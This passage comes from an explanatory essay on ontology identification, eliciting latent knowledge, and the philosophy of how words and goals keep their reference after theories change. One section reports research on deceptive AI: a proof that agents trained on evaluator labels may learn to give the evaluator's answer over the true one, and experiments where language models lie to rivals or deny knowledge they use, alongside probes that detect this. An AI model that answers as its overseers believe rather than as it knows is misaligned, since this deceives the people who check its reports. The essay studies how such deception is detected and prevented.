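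They use "ontology identification" for the case where the AI's model is a network of this kind and the main difficulty is matching it to the human one. The standard illustration is a change in physics, but they consider that unlikely in practice. An AI might instead forecast social trends from high-level principles that don't mention any individual's beliefs or wishes. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which people would hardly recognize the AI's variables as concepts. In 2021 they couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

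A correct match between an AI's concepts and human ones might be easy to recognize once someone found it. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world, along with a video of the result. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves, but only a few years to work out which parts of the code correspond to familiar things. This is only a hope, because nobody has described how to tell whether a match is right.

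### Perfect feedback and dishonest agents

Friedl and four co-authors proved in June 2026 that training on answers doesn't guarantee honesty, even if the AI and its developers share every concept. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he is honest when he repeats their call, even when the call is wrong.

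The two standards coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Developers could then hope to produce honesty by rewarding true answers. The proof shows why this hope can fail outside the training cases:

1. Let U be a goal that rewards true answers, and V a goal that rewards whatever answer the evaluator believes.
2. If the evaluator is right in every training case, the same behaviour maximizes both goals during training.
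3. Consider an agent that understands the environment perfectly and maximizes V everywhere. It gets a perfect score in training.
4. A training method that accepts any agent with a perfect score may therefore produce this one.
5. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. The agent knows the correct answer but gives the evaluator's.

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as sound or faulty and gets them all right. An honest agent and one that predicts the engineer's opinion would both match all 1,000 labels. If another program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest agent reports the fault, while the other agent calls the program sound.

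The situation is worse if the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose she misses one recognizable kind of fault in 50 of the training programs. The honest agent now scores 950, and the other agent still scores 1,000. Friedl's second theorem shows that when an agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because no agent can learn to predict them.

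The impossibility theorem depends on several assumptions. The developers' feedback can depend only on what they observe, the evaluator must be wrong in at least one situation outside training, and the training method must be indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. The last assumption is important because real training methods have built-in tendencies, which might favour honesty. The theorem shows only that behaviour in training can't rule out a dishonest agent, and it doesn't give the probability of one. A method that also inspects the agent's internal activity may avoid the result, since it need not treat an honest and a dishonest agent alike when both perform optimally in training.

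*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence how a language model generalizes. During training, the designers tell the model how strong the oversight is, ranging from weak to strong. At deployment, they ask for behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator, hoping the model already has some idea of what such an evaluator would want. But a model that took "ideal" to mean "the best evaluator seen so far" could fit the same training data.

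Friedl et al. also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables and that every question clearly names one of them, which sets ontology mismatch aside. They acknowledge that without this assumption the problem may be hard even to define, because it's unclear what an honest answer would be when a question concerns a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

### Would safe translation prove too much?

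The write-up *implications of automated ontology identification* supposes that someone has found an automatic way to close this gap. The method takes a predictor and people's answers to a set of easy cases, and it produces a reporter with two guarantees. The safety guarantee is that the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". The generalization guarantee is that it answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set. Both are necessary, because a method could achieve safety alone by memorizing the examples and answering "no" to everything else.

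One could then add the newly answered cases to the easy set, train another predictor and apply the method again. Every reporter is safe, so a combined system that answers "yes" whenever any of them does is safe too. If a suitable predictor always exists, this process could be repeated until it produced an oracle for all cases, including those in which people would have to revise their concepts.

The write-up argues that such revisions depend on people's goals. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organizers could have extended their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. It's unclear how the oracle could know those purposes if it learned only from answers to factual questions.

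This argument is grounds for suspicion, but the write-up doesn't formally prove impossibility. It also doesn't establish that the repeated process would ever reach the end. A sequence of reporters could keep adding cases forever and still miss most of them.

Several readers thought the argument changed the problem. It starts with only cases where the question has an objective answer, but later the oracle has to handle cases where the question's meaning is in doubt, such as whether a diamond is still in the vault after someone has ground it to dust. One reader proposed that the reporter should say "ambiguous" in such cases. A planner that requires a definite "yes" could then choose among plans that keep the diamond intact, and nobody would have to decide whether the dust counts as a diamond.

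The reply was that the reporter would need to know people's values to recognize an ambiguous case. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Its organs work, but it will starve because its molecules now have the opposite handedness from those in its food. The owner, who has never heard of molecular handedness, asks only whether the dog is healthy. The reporter has to know that this change matters for the dog, even though moving or rotating the dog would not matter and the same reflection would not harm a diamond.

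Some of this knowledge is ordinary science. Diamond's crystal structure is the same as its mirror image, but many of the molecules in a dog differ from theirs, so a good predictor would foresee that a mirrored dog can't digest its food. The system still has to connect this fact to what the owner means by "healthy". That seems easy to learn here, because nearly every owner wants a dog that can eat, but it would be harder for a change whose importance people disagree about. The readers' reply therefore works best for narrow questions about diamonds and cameras, as ARC intended, and less well for an AI that searches through very strange plans.

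### Reading answers from inside a network

Experiments on existing models can't yet test such strange cases, but they can test whether a model's internal activity contains a correct answer when its output is wrong. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, which read an answer from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity.

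They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means guesswork and 0 means a perfect ranking in reverse. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts. If the AUROC were 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.1 in untruthful ones, the probe would reach 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.81. On questions harder than those it was trained on, the probe recovered 75% of the gap. A separate method for detecting unusual internal activity flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

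These results are encouraging, but a probe can have the same ambiguity as ARC's reporter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a small game. The prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. With an ally, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on these cases could be detecting either one.

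Jayabahu tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which lied to rivals in every test, so what it told them was always the opposite of the truth. A probe fitted only on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival cases, meaning its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activity, which suggests that the model still represented the truth when it lied.

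Another comparison shows that checking a probe on easy cases helps little. Two probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were both perfectly accurate on new ally cases, but on the same rival cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Fitting the probe on both kinds of case is a remedy only if there are correct labels for the cases where the model lies. Jayabahu had these labels because the experiment supplied the secret value, but the owner of the vault doesn't have them for thefts nobody can detect. Jayabahu adds that the better probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the value from the prompt. None of the models deceived reliably when they had to infer the value themselves, so the main result doesn't extend to that case.

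Some other methods describe what a model represents in language instead of giving a single score. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and they can recover information that is absent from that model's input. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an additional persona inside the model instead of using a separate reader, which gives the persona direct access to what the model represents.

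Auditors may be able to find out what a model knows without looking inside it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave answers suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective methods relied on writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. These experiments test whether a model can be made to reveal a fact that people know how to express. ARC's worst case is harder because the AI's knowledge may not consist of such facts.

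### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

An AI may also have useful concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They write H for human knowledge and M for the machine's knowledge. Most research on interpreting neural networks deals with the overlap between the two, but Schut and colleagues wanted concepts in M − H, which only the machine has.

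They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, represented by a vector v. For each concept, they looked for the vector with the smallest

‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

that satisfied a set of constraints describing the concept. Minimizing this sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries, which helps to leave out irrelevant information. The method also uses AlphaZero's search through possible continuations, so it can find concepts that motivate a plan over several moves as well as features of a single position.

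The researchers then kept only the concepts that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it contained information that appeared in the network's activity for AlphaZero's games but not for human games. It was teachable if another AI without the concept could learn it and use it to solve a task.

In one example from Schut and colleagues, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row and starts moving its pieces to the other side. The researchers suggest that people learn early which ideas are relevant in which positions, while AlphaZero combines the same ideas more freely.

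Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments indicated that they understood its plans. This is good evidence that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but the study was very small. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16. The players might also have simply learned to expect unusual moves. A larger study could test this by showing some players surprising moves that don't share a concept.

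The researchers discarded concepts that another AI couldn't learn, so the grandmasters' success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The method may also miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction. Chess is a favourable setting too, because the grandmasters and AlphaZero start with the same pieces, rules and definition of winning. The grandmasters had to add to their model of chess, but they didn't have to give up any part of it that their goal depended on.

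### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues note that communicating machine concepts may require new language, which they avoided by relying on the grandmasters' ability to learn from examples. In 2025, John Hewitt and colleagues gave a language model a new word and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, using examples of a concept such as flattery or incorrect answers. People could then use the word in a prompt to get responses that fit the concept.

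They also asked the model to explain its new words, and tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. Some explanations worked even though they seemed unrelated to the concept as people understand it. The test therefore shows whether an explanation controls the model, but not whether a reader understands the concept.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, have a similar limitation. One part describes a model's internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description preserves information about the activity, but the description could be in a private code that misleads human readers.

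### Learnable, usable and untranslatable concepts

Someone has learned a machine concept if they can apply it to new cases without the machine's help, as the grandmasters apparently began to do. We may be able to describe other concepts only by their effects. Suppose a medical AI has a variable called "zorp", and doctors know only that patients with higher zorp recover faster. They can use zorp to predict recovery, and perhaps to choose treatments. But they can't tell whether higher zorp also involves a harm they haven't measured, so it would be unwise to make raising zorp a goal in itself.

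A human concept has no exact translation into an AI's model if the model represents two situations identically even though they differ in that concept. For instance, an AI that forecasts social trends without representing individuals might be in the same internal state whether or not a particular woman is happy. No method of reading that state could then determine whether she is happy, so an AI meant to help her would need a richer model.

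People could in principle describe almost any machine concept by listing every case it covers, but the list might be far too long to read. Whether such a concept counts as untranslatable depends on how much time and help people have. A failed attempt to explain it is weak evidence that it can't be translated, because a better teacher or a new word might make it clear.

People who only want an AI to respect their existing goals need a reliable way to calculate their own concepts from its model, and they don't need to learn all of the AI's concepts. But one of those concepts may refer to something they would care about if they understood it. For example, the owner of the mirrored dog has no concept of molecular handedness, so she would not know what to ask before the operation.

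## What goal concepts refer to after a theory changes

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. On this view, the owner of the mirrored dog may have meant something by "healthy" that depends on the handedness of molecules, although she had never heard of molecular handedness. If goals work the same way, they could survive a change of theory, because the agent always wanted the thing its concept referred to, and the new theory describes that thing more accurately.

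### Water before chemistry

In *Meaning and Reference*, Hilary Putnam (1973) imagined a planet almost exactly like ours, called Twin Earth. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, and its people call it "water", but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs. Putnam argued that their words still referred to different liquids, because "water" on Earth already meant H₂O. Someone on Earth who called a bottle of XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been wrong, even though chemists would not have found out for about fifty years.

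On this account, a speaker can explain "water" by pointing to a glass of it. Another liquid is water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass, and scientists may take a long time to find out whether it is.

Saul Kripke took a similar view in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. A name passes from speaker to speaker, so someone can use it to talk about a person while believing almost nothing true about him. Words for natural kinds, such as gold and tigers, work similarly. If gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion and the metal was really blue, newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrites looks like gold but is a different substance.

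Suppose an agent in 1750 has the goal of filling a cistern with water. If its goal is defined by a list of visible properties, XYZ, a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical makeup, would satisfy it. If the agent instead wants the same liquid as in certain samples, it can treat its ignorance of chemistry as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose one spring has a 0.9 chance of containing that liquid and another, independently, has a 0.6 chance. Choosing the first spring succeeds with probability 0.9. A test that identified the liquid in both springs would raise this to 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, so the agent has a reason to learn chemistry. Learning it changes the agent's probabilities but not its goal. Arbital's advice that an agent should treat the meaning of its goal as a fact about the past has the same structure.

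Under externalism, the agent no longer has to search for a definition, but it still has to find the old samples in its new model and work out what makes two liquids the same. This may be easier, but it is still a form of ontology identification.

It also limits who can decide what counts as water. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he relied on people who could. Similarly, the owner of a ring can't make it gold by deciding that it is, and has to accept what an expert finds.

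### Which kind a sample belongs to

A glass of water belongs to many kinds, including H₂O, liquids, drinks and hydrogen compounds, so it's unclear which kind the speaker meant by pointing at it. Heavy water has the same arrangement of atoms as ordinary water, but its hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. Small amounts are harmless, but mammals die if it replaces roughly half the water in their bodies. As with carbon-14, an agent could know all this and still not know whether to put heavy water in the cistern.

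Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, answered that two liquids are the same if they share their important physical properties, and accepted that importance depends on people's interests. The philosopher John Searle thought that people who discover the formula of water can either restrict the word "water" to H₂O or keep using it for anything with water's ordinary properties. A thirsty visitor to Twin Earth would have no reason to refuse XYZ if it were safe to drink, but most people who want a gold ring want real gold.

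Kripke discussed a related argument by Peter Geach, who held that pointing is always ambiguous, so someone who points at Nixon and names him has to mean "that man", or he might be naming Nixon's nose. Kripke replied that a speaker can be mistaken about the category and still refer. A woman who overhears her husband, a mathematician, mutter "Nancy" can wonder whether Nancy is a person or a mathematical object. The example shows that later speakers don't need to know the category, but it doesn't explain how the first speaker's gesture picked out one kind of thing from several.

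The samples may also turn out to be mixed. Kripke allowed for a few pieces of fool's gold among the original samples, since "gold" refers to the kind that almost all of them belong to. If the mixture is more even, he thought people might say there are two kinds of gold or stop using the word. "Jade" actually covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A mineralogist can tell a collector which one she has, but that doesn't settle whether she should want both.

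### Assignments that fit every observation

From 1976 Putnam attacked the realism he had earlier defended, using an argument that made it look far less certain what words refer to. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that the simplest version reassigns words to different things, so that "cat" might refer to cherries.

Suppose a cat is on a mat, and we pair the cat with a cherry and the mat with a tree. We now use each noun to refer to the partner of its usual referent, so "cat" refers to the cherry and "mat" refers to the tree. We use "on" for the relation that holds between two things when the partner of the first is on the partner of the second. "A cat is on a mat" is still true, because the cherry's partner is on the tree's partner. If we adjust every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value, including every report of an observation.

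De Blanc's method had a similar problem with the diamond and the glass, but only because nothing in the model distinguished them. Putnam's argument applies to almost any world and any consistent theory. The argument doesn't change what an agent does, since the same calculations still control its movements, but it matters to anyone who must work out what the agent's goal referred to, such as a helper deciding whether to bring cats or cherries.

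Putnam thought realists were committed to the view that "cat" might mean cherries, which he considered absurd. They might answer that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam replied that "cause" is another word in the theory, and one can reinterpret it along with the rest.

David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argued that this reply confuses two requirements. The realist requires that the things "cat" refers to actually cause people to say "cat", not only that the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'" come out true under some interpretation.

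Lewis preferred a different constraint. Most of the classes one could form are arbitrary, like the object he made up from some coffee, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe. A few follow real similarities in nature, which makes them more "eligible" to be what words refer to. The basic properties of physics are the most eligible. Other classes are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to physics. The chain for cats is long, but far shorter than the chain for a random collection. For Lewis, the right interpretation best balances the eligibility of the referents against the truth of what people believe.

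If Lewis is right, much of a word's reference is beyond anyone's control. But he accepted that the relative weight of the two considerations is vague, and that some rival interpretations would be about equally eligible. One of his examples, from W. V. O. Quine, is whether "rabbit" refers to whole rabbits or to brief stages in their lives. This makes no practical difference in ordinary talk, but it can matter for a goal. If one plan produces ten rabbits that live six months each, and another produces one rabbit that lives ten years, an agent that counts rabbits prefers the first plan, by ten to one. An agent that counts stages of equal length prefers the second, which produces ten rabbit-years instead of five.

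A valued concept might also have a very long physical definition. It could then end up referring to something simpler, unless people's beliefs fit the complicated concept much better. Lewis gave no way to calculate how much better the fit must be.

### The reference of an AI's words and goals

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) uses externalism to argue that learning mainly from text need not prevent a language model's words from referring to things beyond it. In the paper's example, a student named Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, who found the proof. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their marks would refer to nobody.

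Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back to him through other speakers, and the text that trains a language model has such a history too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers as Luke does. To belong, a model might have to intend, at least implicitly, to use words as others do.

Later work has focused on this condition. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but holds that speakers' intentions still help determine reference. Ostertag (2025), in *LMs and Externalism*, considers whether a speaker must defer to the community, as Kripke thought, and grants that a model's words could refer if deference isn't necessary. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), an inherited history may connect a model's words to earlier human uses, but it doesn't explain how reference works inside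 the model.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever argued that existing theories of meaning are modelled too closely on people. They proposed more abstract versions that could apply to other systems, such as an imaginary program that labels loan applicants "high risk". A later essay, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), considers AIs whose concepts get their content in ways unlike ours, and asks when this would be too alien for us to count it as meaning.

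These arguments are mostly about words, and an AI could use "diamond" correctly while pursuing something else. The relevant history for a goal is presumably that of its training signal, which may be as ambiguous as a gesture towards a glass, and was in CoinRun. Externalism can help us identify what the designers asked for, but it wouldn't change what the agent does. Even if philosophers agreed that the CoinRun agent's goal had been about coins all along, the agent would still run past them to the wall.

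### Two kinds of mass

Physicists have already kept the word "mass" through a change of theory. Newton's followers believed both that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity and that its mass is the same for every observer. In special relativity no single quantity does both jobs. Rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass gives the right momentum and grows with speed v:

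m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which quantity Newtonians meant. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, "mass" partially referred to both. On Field's rule, an old statement is true if it is true under both readings, false if it is false under both, and otherwise neither.

For example, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg that passes an observer at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kg.

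| Newtonian statement | As rest mass | As relativistic mass | On Field's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its mass is 1 kg | True | False | Neither |
| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Its mass is more than 0.9 kg | True | True | True |
| Its mass is 2 kg | False | False | False |

The difference between rest mass and relativistic mass was too small to detect in Newton's time. Even at the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than a billionth of a gram for a 1 kg body. At much higher speeds, the difference can reverse a choice. Suppose an agent wants to launch as much mass as possible and can send either a 10 kg probe at 10% of the speed of light or an 8 kg probe at 80%. The first has more rest mass, but the second has more relativistic mass (13.3 kg compared with 10.05 kg). If both probes travelled at the same speed, the 10 kg probe would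 have more mass under either definition, so the old goal still determines some choices.

Some philosophers think that "mass" was never ambiguous in the way Field claims. Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, argues that relativity itself treats mass as a property that doesn't depend on motion, so the word kept its reference. Physicists have largely stopped using relativistic mass, as Vargas (2009) discusses in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*. That is a good reason to use rest mass now, but weak evidence about what earlier physicists meant, since those who measured mass through momentum would have been measuring the relativistic quantity. If Field is right, experts can't discover which mass the agent's goal refers to, and someone has to choose the reading that suits the purpose of the launch.

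### Phlogiston and incommensurability

Some theoretical terms seem to have no referent. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston.

Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that a term from an abandoned theory, such as "dephlogisticated air", can refer to something in one use and to nothing in another. When Priestley reported that he had breathed dephlogisticated air and that his chest felt light, he was referring to the gas in his apparatus, which was oxygen. The term referred to nothing when he used it to mean air that had lost phlogiston, the substance supposedly released in burning, because phlogiston does not exist. A goal of giving a patient dephlogisticated air could therefore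 survive as a goal of giving her oxygen, but a goal of collecting phlogiston could not.

Critics object that Kitcher assigns these referents with hindsight, choosing whichever makes the old chemists right. An agent in the middle of a crisis wouldn't have that hindsight. In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat offers a test that doesn't rely on a later theory in the same way. The test is whether one can specify the supposed referent within the range of conditions where the old theory is accurate. An agent might use such a test to judge which of its present goals are most likely to survive.

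Thomas Kuhn thought Newtonian physics and relativity use the word "mass" for different things, because Newtonian mass is conserved while mass in relativity can be converted into energy. He called such theories incommensurable. People learn "mass", "force" and the laws of motion together, and a new theory changes the whole group at once. A historian can learn the old vocabulary like a foreign language, but may be unable to translate some of its statements into the new one. An agent that could not translate its old goal would have to keep its old model to understand that goal. The scientific community that redefines the vocabulary would have the authority to extend a term, and it may not consider anyone's goals when it does.

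*Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* replies that the reference of such terms can change, but that Kuhn's side hasn't shown that a change of theory changes it. John Norton's *Meaning spaces* suggests that part of the disagreement is about how many meanings are available. If there are only a few, far apart, a word can keep its referent even when people's beliefs about it change a good deal, but if there are many close together, a small change in the theory may shift the referent. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that many useful concepts are widely spaced, but "mass" shows that two good candidate meanings can be almost indistinguishable until someone tests them at high speed.

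### Revising a concept on purpose

People also change concepts deliberately, and Rudolf Carnap called one way of doing this explication. *Engenharia conceptual* (2022) describes explication as replacing an imprecise concept with a more exact one that better serves the explicator's scientific purposes. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced "fish", in the sense of any animal that lives in water, with a narrower concept that excludes whales. They can state more general laws about the narrower group.

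Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a more fruitful one often changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. The objection is especially serious for goals, because an agent that replaces a concept it values may end up wanting something else. Carnap's criteria favour concepts that support general laws, and an AI that applied those criteria to its own goal might redefine "happiness" as whatever it could predict most easily. On Strawson's view, the people who use the everyday concept would have to judge whether the new one still captures what they care about.

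In her ameliorative analysis, Sally Haslanger starts by asking what people need a concept for, and whether another concept would serve their legitimate purposes better. Her best-known proposal defines women, roughly, as people whom society subordinates because it takes them to have female bodies. She designed the definition to explain and oppose injustice, and she accepted that under it a just society would contain no women, though it would still contain females. A machine with the goal of protecting women could do great harm if it adopted this definition without its purpose, because it would have nobody left to protect once it had ended the subordination.

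Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, responds to Strawson's objection and notes that the debate is confused because people start from very different accounts of what is under discussion. Her earlier work drew on externalism to argue that a surprising analysis may show what people's practices had been tracking all along, much as chemists showed what water was. This reply works only if the practices were tracking something definite. Herman Cappelen also starts from externalism but concludes that people have little control over what their words mean, because reference depends on history, experts and the outside world. A designer who writes a better definition for an AI may control what the AI pursues without changing what anyone else means by the word.

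Under Haslanger's approach, everyone with a legitimate purpose for the concept has a say, but the approach doesn't settle whose purposes are legitimate. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law requiring the inspection of fish oil covered whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is, but the jury sided with the inspector. The state legislature soon exempted whale oil. An agent that deferred to the best zoologist would have classified whales correctly but misjudged how the jury would apply the law.

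## Human values after discoveries about the mind

Most human values depend on the concepts "person", "pain" and "choice", and nobody has authority over these the way a legislature has authority over what to do about whale oil. In 2012 Wei Dai asked what people should want if nothing in physics corresponds to these concepts. He argued that in the everyday model, the world consists of oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and a person's pain is like a label attached to her. Selfishness is easy to describe in this model as treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest, but a list of particles and their velocities contains no such labels.

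Wei Dai compared people to a robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics. He thought people avoid a crash by keeping their everyday model and consulting physics only for certain predictions. He doubted that this would still work if minds could be copied or merged. For instance, "one person, one vote" has no clear meaning if a voter can make a thousand copies of herself.

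A commenter replied that people's values already apply to the physical world, because the world produces a person's everyday model and that model produces her judgments. Together, the two steps lead from a physical state to a judgment. This is de Blanc's translation with the brain in place of φ. Wei Dai answered that the first step would have to work for every possible state of the world, and he couldn't see what process would do that.

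### Rescuing a value

Yudkowsky proposed in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, even where nobody could feel it, and scientists then discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone might despair because the universe contains no real heat, only moving particles. Yudkowsky agrees that physics shows heat isn't a basic ingredient of the world, but he calls it a value judgment, unsupported by any experiment, that only basic heat could be worth wanting. Despair is tempting because people's emotions respond to the picture of a warm fire and not to a picture of tiny colliding balls. His remedy is to attach the emotion to the new picture deliberately, by imagining warmth whenever one thinks of fast particles.

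He accepts that consistency alone doesn't favour this choice. A confused person could end up caring about molecular motion, or could lose all interest in warmth. Both results are stable, since neither person would want to become the other. He therefore appeals to people who are still confused, arguing that it isn't sensible to become someone who values nothing.

Rescuing a value is less straightforward when several things fit the old concept. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and fireplaces as one thing and then discovered that it was two, they would by default keep valuing both, but the discovery might change how they feel about one of them.

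The new model may also contain nothing that matches what a person valued. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who valued caloric could look for the closest real thing, perhaps electricity, but a person who likes a warm room doesn't want electricity instead. Yudkowsky suggests going back to the feeling that came before the theory and attaching that to the new model. He recommends the same to someone who thought "good" meant "what God wants" and has stopped believing in God.

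This retreat isn't always necessary. Alice believes in private property and is troubled to learn that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She never based her belief on a false account of matter, so she can say that people own a changing collection of atoms.

### Reduction, revision and elimination

These examples differ in what happened to the thing people valued. In a reduction, it exists and has parts, as heat does. In a revision, something close to it exists but lacks a property people thought it had. In an elimination, nothing close enough exists, as with caloric. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) cites absolute space and time as examples of old concepts that survive as approximations, and adds that science also introduces new entities, such as dark matter.

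Reducing something to more basic parts gives no reason by itself to stop valuing it. After a revision, when the thing turns out to lack a property people thought it had, they have to ask whether they valued that property. For example, many people think that a free choice has no prior causes. If every choice has causes, one can still call a choice free when it comes from a person's own reasons. Someone who blamed wrongdoers only because their choices seemed to have no prior causes would have to blame them less, while someone who cared whether wrongdoers acted on their own reasons could blame them as before. After an elimination, when the thing turns out not to exist, the value has no object, though the feeling behind it may remain.

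People often disagree about which of the three has happened, and they disagree about all of the following cases.

### Personal identity

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memory, intention and character, with no soul or further fact. He then argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. His main example is an imaginary operation on a man whose body is dying. Either half of the man's brain could support his whole mental life.

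1. If surgeons move one half into a new body and destroy the other, the man survives. People have survived the loss of half a brain.
2. Suppose they instead move both halves, each into its own body. Two people wake up with his memories and character.
3. He can't be both of them, because they are two different people.
4. Nothing makes one a better candidate than the other, so he is neither.
5. But his connection to each of them is as good as his connection to the one survivor in step 1, and a second success can't turn the first into a failure.
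6. So he has everything that matters in survival, although nobody afterwards is identical to him.

In this case, someone who valued identity itself would, strangely, pay to have half of his brain destroyed, because a single survivor would be him but neither of two would be. Parfit concluded that people should care about the psychological connections instead. These come in degrees, so it may be reasonable to care less about oneself in forty years than about oneself tomorrow. He found this consoling, and said he cared less about his own death and more about other people. Karnofsky's *What counts as death?* applies what he describes as the same basic idea to digital people.

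Parfit also argued more generally that if identity just consists in other facts, only those facts can matter. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that the same reasoning would show that nothing about people matters, since people consist of particles and particles don't matter in themselves. He thought that people's concern for themselves and their friends had never depended on a belief in souls, so discovering that there are none leaves it intact. In his view, the divided brain is a rare case in which it makes sense to extend that concern to someone who isn't strictly oneself, and it doesn't show that identity is unimportant in other cases.

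Parfit answered that he had in mind a closer relation than the one between people and particles. Someone who knew all the facts about a man's physical and psychological connections, and understood the word "person", could work out whether the man had survived. The remaining question would be about language. Knowing how every particle moved would not tell us in the same way whether the man was in pain.

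In *Beware Selective Nihilism*, Wei Dai (2012) raised a worry like Johnston's about an essay by Yudkowsky. Most people would refuse to enter a machine that destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere, which suggests that they value physical continuity. Yudkowsky had argued that continuity can't depend on keeping the same particles, because in quantum physics particles of one kind have no individual identities. Wei Dai objected that pain and happiness are also missing from fundamental physics, yet nobody proposes to stop caring about them. Yudkowsky said that he still valued continuity but now located it in causes or patterns. A reader defended him on the grounds that pain may reduce to physics while particle identity reduces to nothing. Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky had ruled out only one account of physical continuity.

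Intuitions about such machines also depend on how one describes them. Another reader suggested that viewers accept the transporter in *Star Trek* because it looks like instant travel, and that they would react differently if it slowly burned the passenger to ashes and grew a copy in a vat.

The divided-brain case is stronger evidence than the argument from what identity consists in, because it separates personal identity from psychological continuity, which normally go together, and so lets people consider which one they want. But it supports a change in values only for cases in which a person divides. On either philosopher's view, someone who will never divide can keep the ordinary goal of staying alive, though Parfit thinks he should be less attached to it.

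### Consciousness

Most people think pain is bad because of how it feels, which philosophers call its phenomenal quality. Illusionists hold that phenomenal qualities don't exist, and that introspection misrepresents ordinary brain states as having them. The philosopher Galen Strawson objected that if this were true, nobody would ever have suffered, not even victims of torture, famine and genocide.

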